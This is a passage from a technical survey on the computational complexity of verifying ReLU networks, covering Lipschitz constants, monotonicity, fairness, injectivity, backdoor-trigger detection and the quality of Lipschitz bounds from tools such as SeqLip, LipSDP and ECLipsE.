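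where Z is the set of all sums λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ with every λ between 0 and 1. Such a set is called a zonotope, and the vectors a₁, …, aₙ are its generators.

Every corner v of Z is the gradient of some cell, because v is the only point of Z that maximises z·x for some open set of inputs x, and f(x) = v·x on that set. Conversely, the gradient of every cell is a sum of some of the generators, so it lies in Z. Norms are convex, so the dual norm reaches its maximum over Z at a corner. The Lipschitz constant in the p-norm is therefore the largest dual norm of any point in Z.

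Biases do not change this. Far from the origin, they are too small to matter, so every gradient of the bias-free network still occurs. Biases can create extra cells nearer the origin, but the gradients there are sums of generators, so they also lie in Z.

In the running example, the generators are (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −3), and Z is a hexagon. Its corners are the gradients of the six cells. The two sums that belong to no cell, (0, 0) and (3, 0), lie inside the hexagon.

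### Finding the steepest slope with forward passes

For deeper convex networks, the set of gradients no longer has to fill out a zonotope, but we can still find its extent in any direction. Let f be a convex network on the whole of ℝᵈ, and let f₀ be the same network with all biases set to 0. For every direction c,

the largest value of c·w over the gradients w of all cells is f₀(c).

This is because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so on a line from any point x in direction c, the slope is largest far out. For any t > 0, the ratio f(x + tc)/t equals the output of the same network at c + x/t with every bias divided by t. As t grows, this ratio approaches f₀(c), so the slope must approach f₀(c) too. Computing f₀(c) takes one forward pass, which is a single evaluation of the network.

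The Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is the largest absolute value of any gradient component, so trying c = eᵢ and c = −eᵢ for every input i finds it in 2d forward passes. In the ∞-norm, the constant is the largest value of |w₁| + … + |w_d|. This sum is the maximum of c·w over all vectors c with entries 1 or −1, so finding the constant this way takes 2ᵈ forward passes.

| Norm | Directions c | f₀(c) in the running example | Lipschitz constant |
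|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 4, 1, 3, 3 | 4 |
| ∞-norm | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 5, 6, 3, 2 | 6 |

Both match the values from the cell gradients. Froese and colleagues prove that, for an input-convex network, computing the 1-norm Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time and computing the ∞-norm constant takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial. They solve linear programs over a compact description of the gradients, whereas the argument above uses forward passes. With 13 inputs, that argument needs 8,192 forward passes for the ∞-norm constant, however many cells the network has. Without convexity, both problems are W[1]-hard in d.

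### Checking monotonicity with one forward pass

Setting c = −eᵢ gives the largest value of −wᵢ, so the smallest slope in xᵢ is −f₀(−eᵢ). A convex network on the whole of ℝᵈ is therefore monotone in xᵢ exactly when

f₀(−eᵢ) ≤ 0.

In the running example, f(−1, 0) = 1 and f(0, −1) = 3, so the smallest slopes are −1 in x₁ and −3 in x₂, which match the table of gradients. The function f + x₁ equals 1 − 1 = 0 at (−1, 0), so it is monotone in x₁.

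If the network has one hidden layer and positive output weights, f₀(−eᵢ) is the sum of the absolute values of all negative weights on xᵢ, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight, so the network is monotone in xᵢ only if no weight on xᵢ is negative. Adding a direct linear connection from xᵢ to the output, as in f + x₁, can compensate for negative weights.

On a box, the test is still sound but no longer complete, because the smallest slope may occur only outside the box. For example, ReLU(−x) has slope −1 for negative x but is constant on the interval from 0 to 1. If the network has no biases and the origin is inside the box, the test remains exact, since every cell then overlaps the box.

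In general, however, checking a convex network on a box is as hard as checking any other. The following argument has not been peer reviewed. It adapts the earlier reduction from 3-SAT to networks with one hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let the inputs z₁ to zₙ and t range from 0 to 1, and use these neurons, all with output weight 10:

- for each variable, ReLU(z − 0.8 − 0.1t), which can be active only if z > 0.8,
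- for each variable, ReLU(0.2 − z − 0.1t), which can be active only if z < 0.2,
- for each clause, ReLU(L − 0.7 − 0.1t), where L adds up z for each plain literal and 1 − z for each negated one, and which can be active only if L > 0.7.

The network also includes the term (n + m − ½)·t, which one more neuron can compute because t ≥ 0. All output weights are positive, so the network is convex. If k neurons from the list are active, the slope in t is n + m − ½ − k, because each of them contributes −1.

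The rest of the argument is the same as before. The slope is negative only where every clause neuron and one neuron for each variable are active, and such a point exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

So checking monotonicity on a box is coNP-complete even for convex networks with one hidden layer. The 1-norm Lipschitz constant on a box is also hard to compute. If we drop the term in t and rescale the z inputs so that the slopes with respect to them are below 1, the constant is n + m for a satisfiable formula and at most n + m − 1 otherwise. These results limit the practical value of the one-pass test, since real inputs such as age or income have bounded ranges.

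### Norms strictly between 1 and infinity

For the Euclidean norm, trying a fixed list of directions no longer gives the exact constant, because the steepest gradient can point anywhere. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that computing the exact Euclidean constant is W[1]-hard in d, even for convex networks with one hidden layer and no biases. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* proves the same hardness for the Lₚ constant for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. It also reports two independent proofs, one by Cao, Qi and Wang for the same range of p and one by an automated AI pipeline for p = 2. The proofs are all recent, but they use different reductions, so the result is less likely to be wrong.

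*Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) shows a similar pattern for polytopes described by linear inequalities. Maximising the 1-norm over such a polytope is fixed-parameter tractable in d, but maximising the p-norm is W[1]-hard for every whole number p ≥ 2. This result does not cover convex networks, because describing a zonotope by inequalities can take exponentially more space than listing its generators.

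The reductions in the new proofs have to force a choice of exactly one candidate from each group, such as one vertex of each colour. This is the main obstacle, because each generator of a zonotope can be included or left out independently. All the proofs overcome it by placing the candidates on a circle or a similar curve.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana call their gadget a lifted selector. Suppose there are three candidates, at the points (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) on the unit circle. The generators are the steps from each candidate to the next and from the last candidate to the opposite of the first:

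(−0.6, −0.2), (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.8, −1.6).

Adding a subset of these steps to the first candidate gives eight possible sums. Six of them are a candidate or its opposite, and have length 1. The other two are (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.8), which have length 0.82. A sum therefore has the maximum length only if it is a candidate or its opposite.

Each candidate also has a label, stored in extra coordinates. The steps include the differences between labels, so a sum that ends at a candidate has that candidate's label. Selectors whose choices must agree share label coordinates. If they select matching candidates, two identical labels of length 1 add to a vector of length 2, and otherwise the result is shorter. The whole sum reaches the threshold length only if all the choices agree. The starting points are also generators, with a large entry in another coordinate so that every longest sum includes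 them.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use this to search a large graph for a pattern with k vertices, and their network has 11k + 1 inputs. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* reduces from Multicolored Clique and needs only 2k inputs for p = 2. Under ETH, this reduction rules out N^o(d) running times, so enumeration is essentially optimal for these convex networks as well.

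### Approximation with few inputs

Convexity does help if an approximate answer is enough. For a unit vector u, f₀(u) never exceeds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant L. If u is within an angle θ of the steepest gradient, f₀(u) is at least L·cos θ. We can therefore estimate L by choosing enough unit vectors that every direction is within θ of one of them, evaluating f₀ at each, and taking the largest value.

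In the running example, the largest value over eight evenly spaced directions is 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, in the direction of (1, −1). Every vector is within 22.5° of one of the eight, so L is at most 4.24/cos 22.5° ≈ 4.59. The true value of L is 4.47.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use such a set of directions to approximate L within a factor of 1 + ε in time (1/ε)^O(d) times a polynomial. They state this for one hidden layer, but the argument uses only f₀, so it works for convex networks of any depth. For any fixed ε, this approximation is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d. For general networks with two hidden layers, by contrast, approximation within any finite factor is W[1]-hard in d.

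The number of directions needed for high accuracy still grows quickly with the number of inputs. Keeping the error to at most 1% takes 23 directions with two inputs but more than 300 million with ten. Froese and colleagues describe a randomised alternative for networks with one hidden layer. It replaces the zonotope with a similar one that has only about d·log d/ε² generators, then lists the new zonotope's corners. The number of neurons then hardly affects the running time, but d remains in the exponent.

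Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio of 1 + ε in time f(d) times a polynomial in N and 1/ε. In their reduction, the constants for "yes" and "no" instances differ by a fraction that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the graph, so an algorithm with that running time could use an ε small enough to tell them apart. Froese and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang have an algorithm whose running time grows as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), and that they show ETH rules out (1/ε)^o(d). Reducing the error tenfold multiplies that algorithm's running time by about 3 for two inputs and by about 30,000 for ten.

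### Approximation with many inputs

A coarser guarantee can be computed in polynomial time for any number of inputs. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to bound the Euclidean constant of networks with one hidden layer. They replace each on-or-off choice with a unit vector in a higher-dimensional space. Their bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the maximum over all activation patterns, including patterns that never occur.

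With positive output weights, that maximum equals the true Lipschitz constant, so the bound is at most about 25% too high. In the running example, the bound is exact, at √20 ≈ 4.47. If the output weights have both signs, the maximum over all patterns can itself be an arbitrarily large overestimate of the true constant, so the guarantee doesn't limit how far the bound is above the true constant.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than √(π/2) for convex networks, unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest Euclidean length of ±a₁ ± … ± aₙ within any smaller ratio. This maximum is the Lipschitz constant of the convex network |a₁·x| + … + |aₙ·x|, which has two ReLU neurons per term. The theorem therefore raises the hardness threshold for convex networks from the 1.031 that follows from Max-Cut to about 1.253.

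The difficulty also depends on the norm. For the ∞-norm, Wang and colleagues obtain an approximation ratio below 1.783 in polynomial time. For p strictly between 1 and 2, the results they cite imply that even ratios that grow almost polynomially with the size of the network cannot be achieved in polynomial time. For p = 1, however, computing the Lipschitz constant takes only 2d forward passes.

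## Which other global properties and kinds of network are as hard, easier or harder?

Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds are hard to check even with one hidden layer, but some global properties are easy at that depth. With one hidden layer, crossing a neuron's boundary always changes the gradient by the same vector, up to sign. Some properties only require each of these changes to be zero or to have the right sign, which takes one test per boundary. Monotonicity depends on the sum of the changes, and therefore on which neurons can be active together.

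### Convexity, equivalence and secret inputs

A function is convex if its slope never falls along any straight line. For a network with one hidden layer, we can test this in polynomial time by merging the neurons that share a boundary and checking whether crossing it ever lowers the slope in the direction of travel. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a negative output weight, but both neurons switch at 0, where the slope rises from 1 to 2, so the function is convex. Froese and colleagues describe this test in their zonotope paper. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that every convex network of this depth is an input-convex network.

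Two networks f and g are equivalent if f − g is zero everywhere. If f and g each have one hidden layer, so does f − g. Testing whether f − g has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and evaluating it at one point, then decides equivalence in polynomial time.

Non-interference requires that a secret input have no effect on the output. Wurm reduces it to equivalence by giving two copies of the network the same public inputs but independent secret ones. With one hidden layer, this is again easy to check, even if every neuron uses the secret input. The network

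ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s)

computes (x + s) − s = x, so s has no effect.

A second hidden layer makes all three properties hard. Positivity, which asks whether a network g is positive somewhere, is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer. ReLU(g) is zero everywhere exactly when g is never positive, so equivalence is coNP-complete for networks with two hidden layers. Non-interference is also coNP-complete for these networks, because the input t affects ReLU(g(x) − ReLU(t)) exactly when g is positive somewhere.

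To show that checking convexity is hard, Froese and colleagues use the clique network f, whose maximum is T if the graph has a clique and at most T − 1 otherwise. The network ReLU(f − (T − 1)) always lies between 0 and 1. A convex function with an upper bound on the whole space must be constant, so this new network is convex exactly when the graph has no clique. Even checking whether a network of this depth computes a single linear formula is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether there is more than one linear region is NP-complete.

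### Allowing a tolerance

Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks. Wurm points out that if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will violate the property, typically by a tiny margin. He suggests instead comparing two groups of inputs and requiring every output from one group to be within δ of some output from the other. This condition has the form "for every input there exists another", which puts it in a class above coNP.

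The verification problem is still in coNP for a simpler tolerance, which requires that changing the secret input, with the public inputs fixed, never changes the output by more than δ. Like monotonicity, this requirement is a claim about all pairs of inputs.

However, the tolerance δ makes the problem hard even with one hidden layer. The clique network f has minimum 0, so if every input is secret and δ = T − ½, f meets the requirement exactly when there is no clique. For the same reason, checking whether f agrees with the zero network to within T − ½ is coNP-hard. No referee has checked these arguments or the other unsourced constructions below.

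Global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to have outputs within δ. If ε is at least the diameter of the domain, this limits the difference between the largest and smallest outputs to δ, so the clique network can be used to show that verifying global robustness is also coNP-hard. Wurm notes that individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar scores, is a property of this kind.

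### Fairness and stability

In Wurm's version of counterfactual fairness, flipping a protected input t to 1 − t must never change the class that the network assigns. He proves that checking this is coNP-complete, using networks with several hidden layers. One is enough. Suppose a network accepts an applicant when

f(x) − (T − 1) − 2(1 − t)

is positive, where f is the clique network and t is between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the expression is at most −1, so the network rejects everyone. At t = 1 it accepts some x exactly when the graph has a clique. Without a clique it rejects everyone at every t, so it is unfair exactly when a clique exists.

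Engineers prove that a system settles at a rest point by using a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at that point, is positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a ReLU network to serve as V and check it one cell at a time. They state that checking the first two conditions, together called positive-definiteness, is coNP-complete.

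Their proof has a gap, because it relies on a theorem about quadratic functions and gives no reduction to ReLU networks. But the claim is correct, as the network for Positive Cut shows. For a graph with n vertices and whole-number edge weights, let g(x) = Σ w_uv·|x_u − x_v| as before, and define

V(x) = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/n − g(x).

If g is never positive, V is positive everywhere except at the origin. Otherwise, some split of the vertices gives a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 and where g is at least 1. At most n − 1 of the coordinates are 1, so V is negative there. V has one hidden layer and no biases, so it is also negative somewhere in every box around the origin.

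Checking that V decreases can be hard for a different reason. The gradient of V is constant within each cell, but its product with the system's velocity may be a complicated function of the state. Yarbrough and colleagues prove hardness by reducing from quadratic programming, so in their proof the difficulty comes from the system's motion.

### Injectivity

A layer of ReLU neurons is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters for recovering the input from the output. A layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every cell, the active neurons' weight vectors span the whole d-dimensional space. The three neurons of the running example are not injective as a layer. Only the first is active at (5, 2) and at (4.9, 2.3), and both points give the output (17, 0, 0).

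Froese and colleagues' 2024 paper on injectivity proves that checking this condition is coNP-complete. The proof starts from a directed graph. One vertex is fixed at 0 and every other vertex gets an input. Each edge gets a neuron that computes the ReLU of the difference between the values at its two ends, so the order of the vertices' values determines which neurons are active. The weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space exactly when their edges connect all the vertices.

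When the number of inputs, d, is small, injectivity of one layer is much easier to check than monotonicity. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues searches for a cell where the weight vectors of the active neurons span fewer than d dimensions. It chooses neurons to be active one at a time. At each step, it looks for a remaining point where no neuron that would add a dimension is active. If it finds one, the layer is not injective. Otherwise, at least one such neuron is active at every remaining point, and Helly's theorem implies that some d + 1 of these neurons cover all those points. The algorithm tries each of the d + 1 in turn. Each choice adds a dimension, so a branch ends after at most d choices.

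The number of branches is therefore at most about (d + 1)^d, however many neurons the layer has. With five inputs, that limit is about 7,776, while a layer of 1,000 neurons can have 8.3 × 10¹² cells.

Deeper networks lose this advantage. Let f be a network with one hidden layer, and consider the map that sends (x, t) to x together with

t − 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, this last output always rises with t. If f(x) > 0, it rises, falls and rises again, so it takes some value twice. The map is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. Froese and colleagues conclude that, with the number of inputs as the parameter, detecting a failure of injectivity is W[1]-hard for networks with two hidden layers and hard for higher levels of the W-hierarchy for networks with more layers.

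### Is there a trigger that works on every input?

A backdoored network behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, which makes it output a chosen class. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether some trigger makes the network output that class on every input containing it. A verifier can check a single trigger, but a patch of k black-or-white pixels has 2ᵏ possible triggers.

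Wurm proves that if trigger values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "there exists … such that for all …" at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. He reduces from the problem of deciding whether a formula with two groups of variables, u and v, can be made unsatisfiable by some setting of u. The network M counts satisfied clauses, as in his monotonicity proof. The trigger sets the inputs for u, and the network outputs the target class when M's output is below m − ½, where m is the number of clauses.

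In the formula (not-u or not-v) and (not-u or v), setting u = 1 leaves the contradictory requirements not-v and v, so M never exceeds 1 and the network always outputs the target class. Setting u = 0 satisfies both clauses, so u = 0 is not a trigger.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the trigger problem, even if it can call a perfect robustness verifier at every step.

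If triggers can take any real value, Wurm's reduction fails, because u = ½ gives both u and not-u the value 0. For the formula (u or not-u or u), which is always true, u = ½ makes M = 0 and so wrongly counts as a trigger. Wurm leaves the complexity of the real-valued problem open, but adding a penalty to M appears to settle it. For each trigger value, the penalty adds 2m times its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which ReLUs can compute.

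Suppose rounding the trigger gives an assignment of u that some v can satisfy, and let η be the largest distance. Each clause then has a literal with a value of at least 1 − 2η, so M is at least m − 2mη. The penalty is at least 2mη, so the total is at least m and the trigger fails. A fractional trigger can therefore work only if its rounded version does. Wurm shows that the real-valued problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

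### Uncertain weights

Faults in computer memory or imprecise analog hardware can change a network's weights. Wurm models this by letting each weight lie anywhere in a given interval and asks whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output. This makes the weights unknowns, which the network multiplies together.

The problem therefore belongs to ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Wurm proves that the weight problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even if every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network is linear and easy to verify.

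For example, a network that receives the input 1 can pass it through weights p and q in turn to output pq, and can also output p and q separately. If the forbidden outputs are those with pq = 1 and p = 2q, the only positive weights that produce one are p = √2 and q = 1/√2. Both are irrational, so the bad weights cannot be written as fractions and serve as a short proof in the usual way.

The example and Wurm's proof both use q in two places. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, but the complexity of the problem without sharing is open. The problem stays hard even when the widths of the intervals shrink polynomially as the number of weights grows. Mixed-integer linear programs, which many verifiers use, cannot directly express products of unknown weights.

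The table compares these problems. Where it lists a property as hard with one hidden layer, that depth comes from unreviewed arguments given above or in earlier sections, except in the rows for the Lipschitz bound, injectivity and uncertain weights.

| Property or question | Class | Hidden layers at which hardness starts | Source | Status of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | coNP-complete | 1 | *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* | Peer-reviewed, IJCNN 2025 |
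| Lipschitz bound | coNP-complete | 1 | Froese and colleagues | Peer-reviewed, ICLR 2026 |
| Global robustness, fairness | coNP-complete | 1 | Wurm | Preprint |
| Positive-definiteness | coNP-complete | 1 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Preprint |
| Injectivity | coNP-complete | 1, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs until 2 | Froese and colleagues | Peer-reviewed, COLT 2025 |
| Equivalence, non-interference | coNP-complete | 2 | Wurm | Preprint |
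| Convexity | coNP-complete | 2 | Froese and colleagues | Preprint extending the ICLR paper |
| Backdoor trigger | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | At most 2 | Wurm | Preprint |
| Forbidden output under uncertain weights | ∃ℝ-complete | 1, even without ReLUs | Wurm | Preprint |

Wurm discloses that he used a language model to draft some of the preprint's arguments and says that he checked every proof.

### Other activation functions

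Verifying monotonicity stays in coNP for any piecewise linear activation function, such as leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. But if neurons can square their inputs, a network can multiply, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. The network can then compute t·p(z) for a polynomial p, which is monotone in t exactly when p is never negative. Deciding whether p is never negative is coNP-hard even for polynomials of degree four.

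Wurm states that checking monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard for networks with any non-linear polynomial activation or any of the usual sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions. (∀ℝ is to ∃ℝ as coNP is to NP.) He bases this on earlier proofs that reachability, whether some input produces an output in a given set, is ∃ℝ-hard for these networks.

But the monotonicity proof does not transfer as written. Its last step relies on ReLU(−t) being constant for t ≥ 0, whereas sigmoid(−t) decreases as t increases. The proof also needs a network whose output stays between 0 and 1, and a non-constant polynomial cannot stay in that range over the whole input space. The claim may well be true, but it needs a different proof.

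### Finite precision

Computers round numbers as they evaluate a network, and this can break monotonicity. For positive x, ReLU(0.6x) − ReLU(0.4x) increases with slope 0.2. But if a computer rounds each product to the nearest whole number, the output falls from 1 − 0 = 1 at x = 1 to 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 2. The number formats used in practice round much more finely, but they can still cause smaller decreases.

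Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study verification under quantised arithmetic in the preprint *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. If linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs, the problem remains in NP, as with exact arithmetic. If the description can refer to individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with bounded exponents, and it may be harder still for general floating-point numbers. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

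This extra difficulty should not affect monotonicity in a fixed format such as 32-bit floating point. A pair of inputs that violates monotonicity then has a short description, and a checker can run the network on both and compare the outputs. The problem is therefore in coNP, whatever the rounding rules.

### Random changes to the weights

Smoothed analysis is the study of whether hard instances remain hard after small random changes. Soltanalian's preprint gives a hardness result for networks perturbed by Gaussian noise that is clipped and rounded. The verifier knows the noisy weights, so the problem does not move to ∃ℝ as it does when the weights are unknown.

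The 3-SAT network with one hidden layer shows directly that small noise does not make monotonicity easy to check. The network's slope in t is at least ½ everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and −½ somewhere if it is satisfiable. An extra neuron ReLU(1 + t), which is active on the whole domain, can supply the linear term.

Suppose every weight and bias, including those that were zero, changes by at most 1/(100(n + m + 2)). Each neuron's input then shifts by at most about 0.01, which is too little for the variable and clause neurons to activate in a combination that does not correspond to a satisfying assignment. The slope on each cell changes by less than 0.15, so the smallest slope keeps its sign. The noisy network is therefore monotone exactly when the original was, and a verifier with polynomial expected running time on such networks would solve 3-SAT in polynomial expected time.

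For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the permitted change is about 0.00002, while the weights range from 0.1 to about 500. This argument does not cover larger noise, which could change whether the network is monotone.

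## How good are the Lipschitz bounds that tools compute?

No polynomial-time algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant exactly unless P = NP, so every tool is either inexact or slow in the worst case. An upper bound still guarantees a maximum rate at which the output can change. A lower bound is easy to get, since the norm of the gradient at any point inside a cell gives one, but it doesn't limit how fast the output changes elsewhere in the domain.

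Some tools return estimates that can be above or below the true Lipschitz constant. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists several methods that use extreme value theory. One of these, CLEVER, samples gradients in many random batches, fits a probability distribution to the largest value in each batch, and extrapolates. In tests by Jordan and Dimakis, its estimate was on average 37% too low for one set of networks and 28% too high for another.

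### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest upper bound on a ReLU network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. ReLUs never move two values further apart, so the bound holds over the whole input space.

For the running example f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), the first layer has spectral norm √15 and the output weights (1, 1, 1) have norm √3. Their product gives a Lipschitz bound of √45 ≈ 6.71, while the true constant is 4.47. The first layer stretches the direction (1, −2) most, and a step in that direction changes the three weighted sums by 1, −5 and 7. The output layer responds most strongly when all three neurons change by the same amount. The true constant could equal the bound only if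 a single step did both.

The product takes little time even for large networks, but its errors multiply with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer. With so few inputs, a grid search over the input space finds a gradient close to the steepest one. The table also includes their method, SeqLip.

| Hidden layers | Steepest gradient found | SeqLip | Product of norms |
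|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 6 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

With three hidden layers the product is about 5 times too large, and with nine it is more than 1,000 times too large.

### SeqLip

SeqLip accounts for the mismatch between neighbouring layers. With one hidden layer, it returns the maximum over all activation patterns. This bound is exact for f, but for g, the version of f with output weights (1, −1, 1), it is 6.40 instead of 5.39.

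For networks with more than one hidden layer, SeqLip splits each inner weight matrix between the two hidden layers it connects. It then solves a separate maximisation for each hidden layer and multiplies the results. In the ideal case, where each weight matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, every wide hidden layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. Nine such layers would lower it by a factor of about 30,000, but the table shows a factor of only about 8.

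The result is an upper bound only if every maximisation is exact. A layer of m neurons has 2ᵐ patterns, and Scaman and Virmaux try them all only for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers they use gradient ascent, which can stop short of the maximum, so the result could be below the true constant. The error was at most 1% in the cases they could check. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, this greedy version gave 5.45 million, compared with 36.2 million for the product of norms. The smaller figure is an estimate, not a guarantee, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left SeqLip out of their comparison in *ECLipsE* for that reason.

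### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, became the standard for accurate Euclidean bounds. It compares two inputs that differ by Δx. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δv and its output by Δz. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which is equivalent to

Δz·(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

To prove a bound L for a network with one hidden layer and output weights c₁, …, cₙ, it is enough to find multipliers λₖ ≥ 0 such that

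L²·‖Δx‖₂² − (Σ cₖΔzₖ)² − Σ λₖ·Δzₖ·(Δvₖ − Δzₖ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δz₁, …, Δzₙ, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. For any real pair of inputs, the last sum is at least 0, so the change in output, Σ cₖΔzₖ, is at most L·‖Δx‖₂ in absolute value. The left side is a quadratic expression, and it is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest such L is therefore a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

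For f, the multipliers 4, 5 and 4 prove the exact bound L² = 20. With these values, the left side equals

20·‖Δx − s/40‖₂² + (Δz₁ − ¾Δz₂ − Δz₃)² + (15/8)·Δz₂²,

where s = 4Δz₁·(3, 1) + 5Δz₂·(−1, 2) + 4Δz₃·(1, −3). A sum of squares is never negative.

The slope constraint allows each neuron any slope from 0 to 1, independently of the others. LipSDP therefore can't give a value below the maximum over all activation patterns, and for g it gives 6.40, the same as SeqLip. More generally, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) states that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, so LipSDP does not usually return the exact constant even for one hidden layer.

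Deeper networks need a larger matrix with a block for each layer. Two versions are sound: LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer and is faster but looser. A third version, LipSDP-Network, is unsound. It also couples pairs of neurons in the same layer, assuming that the differences Δv₁ − Δv₂ and Δz₁ − Δz₂ satisfy the slope constraint too. If both weighted sums rise by 1 and only the first neuron is active, the outputs rise by 1 and 0, and the constraint would require 1·(0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron to avoid the published counterexamples to LipSDP-Network.

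### Solving one layer at a time

For h hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani put the cost of LipSDP at about h⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies the running time by about 16. Their method, ECLipsE, replaces the large matrix with a sequence of small ones. It starts with the identity matrix M₀ and computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ

for each hidden layer i, where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. If all the Mᵢ have only positive eigenvalues, the last one gives a valid bound. This decomposition loses no accuracy by itself. ECLipsE loses some because it fixes each layer's multipliers by looking only one layer ahead.

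The running time falls to about h·m⁴. The ECLipsE-Fast variant computes one multiplier per layer from a formula and takes time of about h·m³. Its bounds are 5.11 for f and 6.49 for g.

The next table shows the paper's results on networks with random weights. Each bound is given as a fraction of the product of norms, so 0.765 means the bound is 23.5% lower than that product. The paper counts the output layer, so its 20-layer network has 19 hidden layers.

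| Hidden layers × neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 × 80 | 0.765 in 303 s | 0.765 in 28 s | 0.881 in 0.05 s |
| 99 × 80 | no result in 15 min | 0.557 in 157 s | 0.751 in 0.14 s |
| 49 × 1,000 | no result in 30 min | no result in 30 min | 0.912 in 16 s |

ECLipsE-Fast handled 49,000 neurons in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product of norms. The comparison also does not show how far any of these bounds is from the true constant. Its use of random weights is a further limitation, because Jordan and Dimakis found that the errors of several estimators grew as a network trained. Xu and Sivaranjani found that the methods gave very similar bounds on trained handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 to 400 neurons. But the methods share the same relaxation, so their bounds could all be too high.

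LipSDP remains the benchmark for tightness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight. It also covers EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal value, but EP-LipSDP's bounds are about as tight as LipSDP's only if the solver gets close to that optimum. LipDiff, which also uses eigenvalue optimisation, returned values 1.7 to 156 times the product of norms in the 2024 tests on networks with 80 neurons per layer.

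### Bounds on a region

The methods described so far give one bound for the whole input space. On a small region, many neurons never switch between active and inactive, and a tool can use this to compute a tighter bound for that region.

Bound propagation uses intervals to bound the gradient. It first computes a range for every neuron's weighted sum, layer by layer. A neuron is always active if its whole range is positive, and always inactive if its whole range is negative. The method then works backwards from the output to find a range for each component of the gradient.

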